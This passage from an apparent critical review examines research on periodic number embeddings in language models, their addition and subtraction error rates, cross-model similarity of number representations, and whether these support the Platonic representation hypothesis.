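Kadlčík and colleagues also tested how well the models add and subtract. The additions used operands from 1 to 499, and the subtractions used operands below 1,000 and had positive results. The prompts contained no solved examples and used the wording that had worked best on the 1B models.

| Model | Wrong additions | Wrong subtractions |
|---|---|---|
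| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21% | 28.08% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12% | 0.36% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21% | 0.17% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05% | 0.37% |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58% | 1.42% |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45% | 0.15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24% | 0.01% |
| Phi 4 15B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

OLMo 2 32B is the only model singled out for its weak wave pattern, but it makes a quarter as many addition errors as the 13B model. OLMo 2 1B has the waves but gets more than a fifth of additions wrong. Visible waves in the embeddings are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for accurate addition.

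OLMo 2 32B does worse on subtraction, making more than twice as many errors as the 13B model. Its missing waves are unlikely to be the cause, since the 7B model has waves and almost the same error rate as the 32B model. The prompt was chosen for small models and may also suit some larger models better than others.

Kadlčík and colleagues do not explain the exception, but they say it calls into question how far conclusions like those of Zhou and colleagues generalise. Size alone cannot be the cause, because Llama 3 70B has more than twice as many parameters and still shows regular waves. The way the tokenizer splits numbers is also an unlikely cause, because every model in the study has a single token for each number from 0 to 999, and the smaller OLMo 2 models show the pattern.

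The waves may be present in OLMo 2 32B but buried in noise. The weak frequencies in its spectrum are all noticeably stronger than those of the other models, which is the effect random noise would have. One possible source is number embeddings that kept more of their random starting values, as Papadimitriou and Prince found for rare words in other models. Kadlčík and colleagues computed the spectra after principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most and could discard a weak wave. Their probe works on the full embedding, but with at most 950 training numbers it could also miss a weak signal.

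Fu and colleagues probed eight models, but no OLMo model, so their results do not settle whether OLMo 2 32B has readable residues despite its irregular spectrum. A linear probe for the last digit would be a simple first test.

Another possibility is that OLMo 2 32B creates the periodic features after the embedding stage. A thousand different vectors are enough to tell the numbers apart, and the first layers could convert them into a more regular form. Mistral 7B must do something similar, because it has embeddings only for single digits.

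Štefánik and colleagues developed a stricter probe that could be used to test this. Each of its features is a single sine wave, and training adjusts the wave's frequency, height and starting point. They applied it to the hidden states of six models processing numbers in recipes, medical codes, dates and word problems, and tested it on numbers absent from its training set. Accuracy was above 80% in most layers, and the exceptions were mostly in the first or last layer. In the middle layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the probe needed only a few waves, whereas the information in the embeddings was spread over many features.

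If the stricter probe worked on the middle layers of OLMo 2 32B, the model would differ from the others only in where the waves appear. If it failed there too, the model would be a much stronger counterexample to the idea that large language models rely on waves to add. That evidence would still come from only one training run, and a second 32B model trained from a different random seed might match the other models.

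### Comparing the embeddings of different models

Kadlčík and colleagues fitted a new sinusoidal probe to each model, so the probes' success on many models does not show that the models' embeddings match. Štefánik and colleagues compared the embeddings of eight Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models directly and concluded that number representations are "almost perfectly universal". Their study, presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, is not independent of the earlier one, because the team included all five people who developed the sinusoidal probe.

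Their first measure, representational similarity analysis, compares models by the similarities between number embeddings within each model. Coordinates cannot be compared directly, because the third coordinate in one model has no particular relation to the third in another, and the models may differ in width. A thousand numbers form 499,500 pairs, and each pair gets a similarity score. The correlation between two models' lists of scores measures how far they agree on which numbers are alike.

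For every pair of models, this correlation was higher for numbers than for 1,000 random word pieces that all the vocabularies share. It was high both within and between families, although some models, especially in the Phi family, matched the others less well.

This is good evidence that the models arrange numbers in a similar way, but the arrangement need not be periodic. If embeddings change gradually with magnitude in two models, 500 will be closer to 510 than to 900 in both, and the similarity lists will correlate even if only one model has a wave of period 10. Random word pieces have no comparable order, so they are a weak baseline. Removing the slow waves from the embeddings before comparing them would test agreement on last digits more directly.

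The second measure is the overlap between two models' strongest frequencies. Štefánik and colleagues apply PCA and a Fourier transform to each model's number embeddings and rank the frequencies by strength. They take the top k from each model and divide the number of frequencies on both lists by the number on at least one. If one model's top three periods are 10, 5 and 2, and another's are 10, 5 and 3.33, two periods are on both lists and four are on at least one, so the overlap is 0.5.

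The eight models all had the same top 63 frequencies, giving an overlap of 1 for every pair at k = 63. This value was chosen because it was the largest k with complete overlap, so the perfect score follows from the choice of k. The finding is that the agreement extends as far as 63 frequencies.

This is far more agreement than chance would produce. Two random selections of 63 from the 500 possible frequencies would share about 8, for an overlap of 0.07. Complete agreement would also break if the 63rd and 64th frequencies changed places in a single model. This did not happen in any of the eight, which suggests that these frequencies stand out clearly from the rest.

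However, the measure is a weak test of agreement on periods 2, 5 and 10. Only five frequencies are harmonics of period 10, so at least 58 of the 63 are not. Many of those are probably slow waves that reflect magnitude, which would tend to rank highly in different models anyway.

The overlap also ignores the order within the top 63, so a model in which period 10 is strongest counts as identical to one in which it ranks 60th. Even identical peaks do not guarantee that residues are readable, as the LSTM trained on web text showed.

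Neither measure resolves the case of OLMo 2 32B. Štefánik and colleagues excluded models with more than 30 billion parameters, so it is presumably not among their eight models. Their results are therefore compatible with the exception, but "almost perfectly universal" describes a sample without the one known irregular model. If OLMo 2 32B were added to the frequency comparison and its top frequencies matched those of the other models, the noise explanation would become more plausible.

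### Badly decoded numbers and wrong answers

Kadlčík and colleagues looked for a link between irregular embeddings and arithmetic errors in six models, leaving out OLMo 2 32B. They counted how many wrong answers involved an operand that the sinusoidal probe had failed to decode.

| Model | Share of addition errors | Share of subtraction errors |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 39.12% | 9.06% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 21.34% | 29.51% |
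| OLMo 2 13B | 41.22% | 26.83% |
| Llama 3 1B | 4.61% | 0.39% |
| Llama 3 3B | 1.24% | 1.04% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.01% | 0.00% |

They conclude that embedding quality affects arithmetic, partly because the shares tend to be higher in models that the probe decodes less well. But this pattern would appear even if the two were unrelated, because the more numbers a probe misses, the more problems contain at least one of them, whether or not the model solves those problems. The shares are meaningful only when compared with how often badly decoded numbers occur in all the problems.

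For Llama 3 1B, this baseline follows from the four numbers the probe missed, assuming the test covered every possible pair. Only one of them, the number 4, can be an operand in the additions. It occurs in 997 of the 249,001 problems (0.4%) but in 4.61% of the errors, so sums with 4 are more than eleven times as common among the errors as among the problems.

The subtractions do not show this effect. They can include 4, 977 and 999, and at least one of these numbers occurs in 2,991 of the 498,501 problems, or 0.6%. Among the errors, the share is lower, at 0.39%. In this model, then, only one number in one operation gives evidence of a link.

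The OLMo 2 shares are larger but harder to judge without the list of missed numbers. If errors were unrelated to decoding and spread evenly, a share of 41.22% would require the probe to miss about 23% of the operands. That many misses would be unlikely if the probe is as accurate on the 13B model as Kadlčík and colleagues' general description suggests. A link between errors and decoding therefore seems plausible there, but its strength is uncertain.

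Kadlčík and colleagues also adjusted Llama 3 1B's embeddings of 0, 4, 977 and 999 so that the trained probe would decode them correctly. They did this by gradient descent, with the probe frozen. On problems with at least one of these numbers as an operand or answer, the model's error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication.

This experiment is stronger evidence than the error shares because it changes the embeddings and measures the effect. It also suggests that the probe captures a pattern the model can use, since the embeddings were adjusted only to satisfy the probe, without using the answers. But Kadlčík and colleagues describe the experiment as anecdotal in scale, and they report no control that moved the same embeddings equally far in other directions. Even with the adjusted embeddings, the model fails on these sums about five times as often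 as on additions in general, although the two sets of problems differ.

Two of the four numbers, 0 and 999, are at the ends of the range, where a probe has neighbouring numbers on only one side to learn from. The probe may have missed them for that reason, even if their embeddings were sound. The published error rates combine all four numbers, so they do not show which repairs helped. Separate results for each number would show whether repairing an embedding helps only when it was irregular.

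Štefánik and colleagues probed the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B layer by layer as it did calculations. The probe recovered the correct result far more often when the model went on to answer correctly. They suggest that accuracy may depend on how well the model maintains its sinusoidal representation. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that a model about to answer 109 instead of 108 may represent 109 with perfectly regular waves, in which case the probe would decode 109 accurately but be scored as wrong. Scoring the probe against the model's own answer as well would distinguish a distorted wave from a calculation error.

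### Convergence with size

The Platonic representation hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024) holds that as models become larger and more capable, their representations grow more alike because they all learn about the same reality. Agreement across the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families fits this hypothesis, but the details of the number embeddings support it less well.

OLMo 2 32B is the largest model tested in its family and the best at addition, yet its embeddings look least like the others'. The Phi models are a milder exception, matching the others less closely in the similarity analysis even though Phi 4 15B makes fewer arithmetic errors than any other model tested. Agreement between number embeddings therefore does not increase steadily with model size or skill. These exceptions do not refute a claim about general trends, and the hypothesis could still hold for the models' hidden states.

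Residues mod 2, 5 and 10 can already be read almost perfectly from the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which leaves little room for readability to increase with model size. These features therefore cannot be a result of larger model size.

Similarity scores can also rise with model size because random differences between coordinates average out more completely in wider embeddings, so the same shared trend can produce a higher correlation. A convincing test of convergence would need a baseline for each width, such as embeddings with the same slow trend and artificial noise, and a separate measurement of the periodic part of the embeddings.

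Even a clear trend would not show what the models are converging on. Ten is not special in whole-number arithmetic, and networks trained to add in base 15 learned different residues. Models that agree on period 10 have learned how people write numbers, and training on similar decimal text could produce that agreement even if the models were not converging on a shared representation of the world. Training otherwise identical models on text with numbers in different bases would distinguish the two explanations. If the agreement depends on notation, it should weaken, while any structure that reflects the numbers themselves, such as their order and size, should remain.
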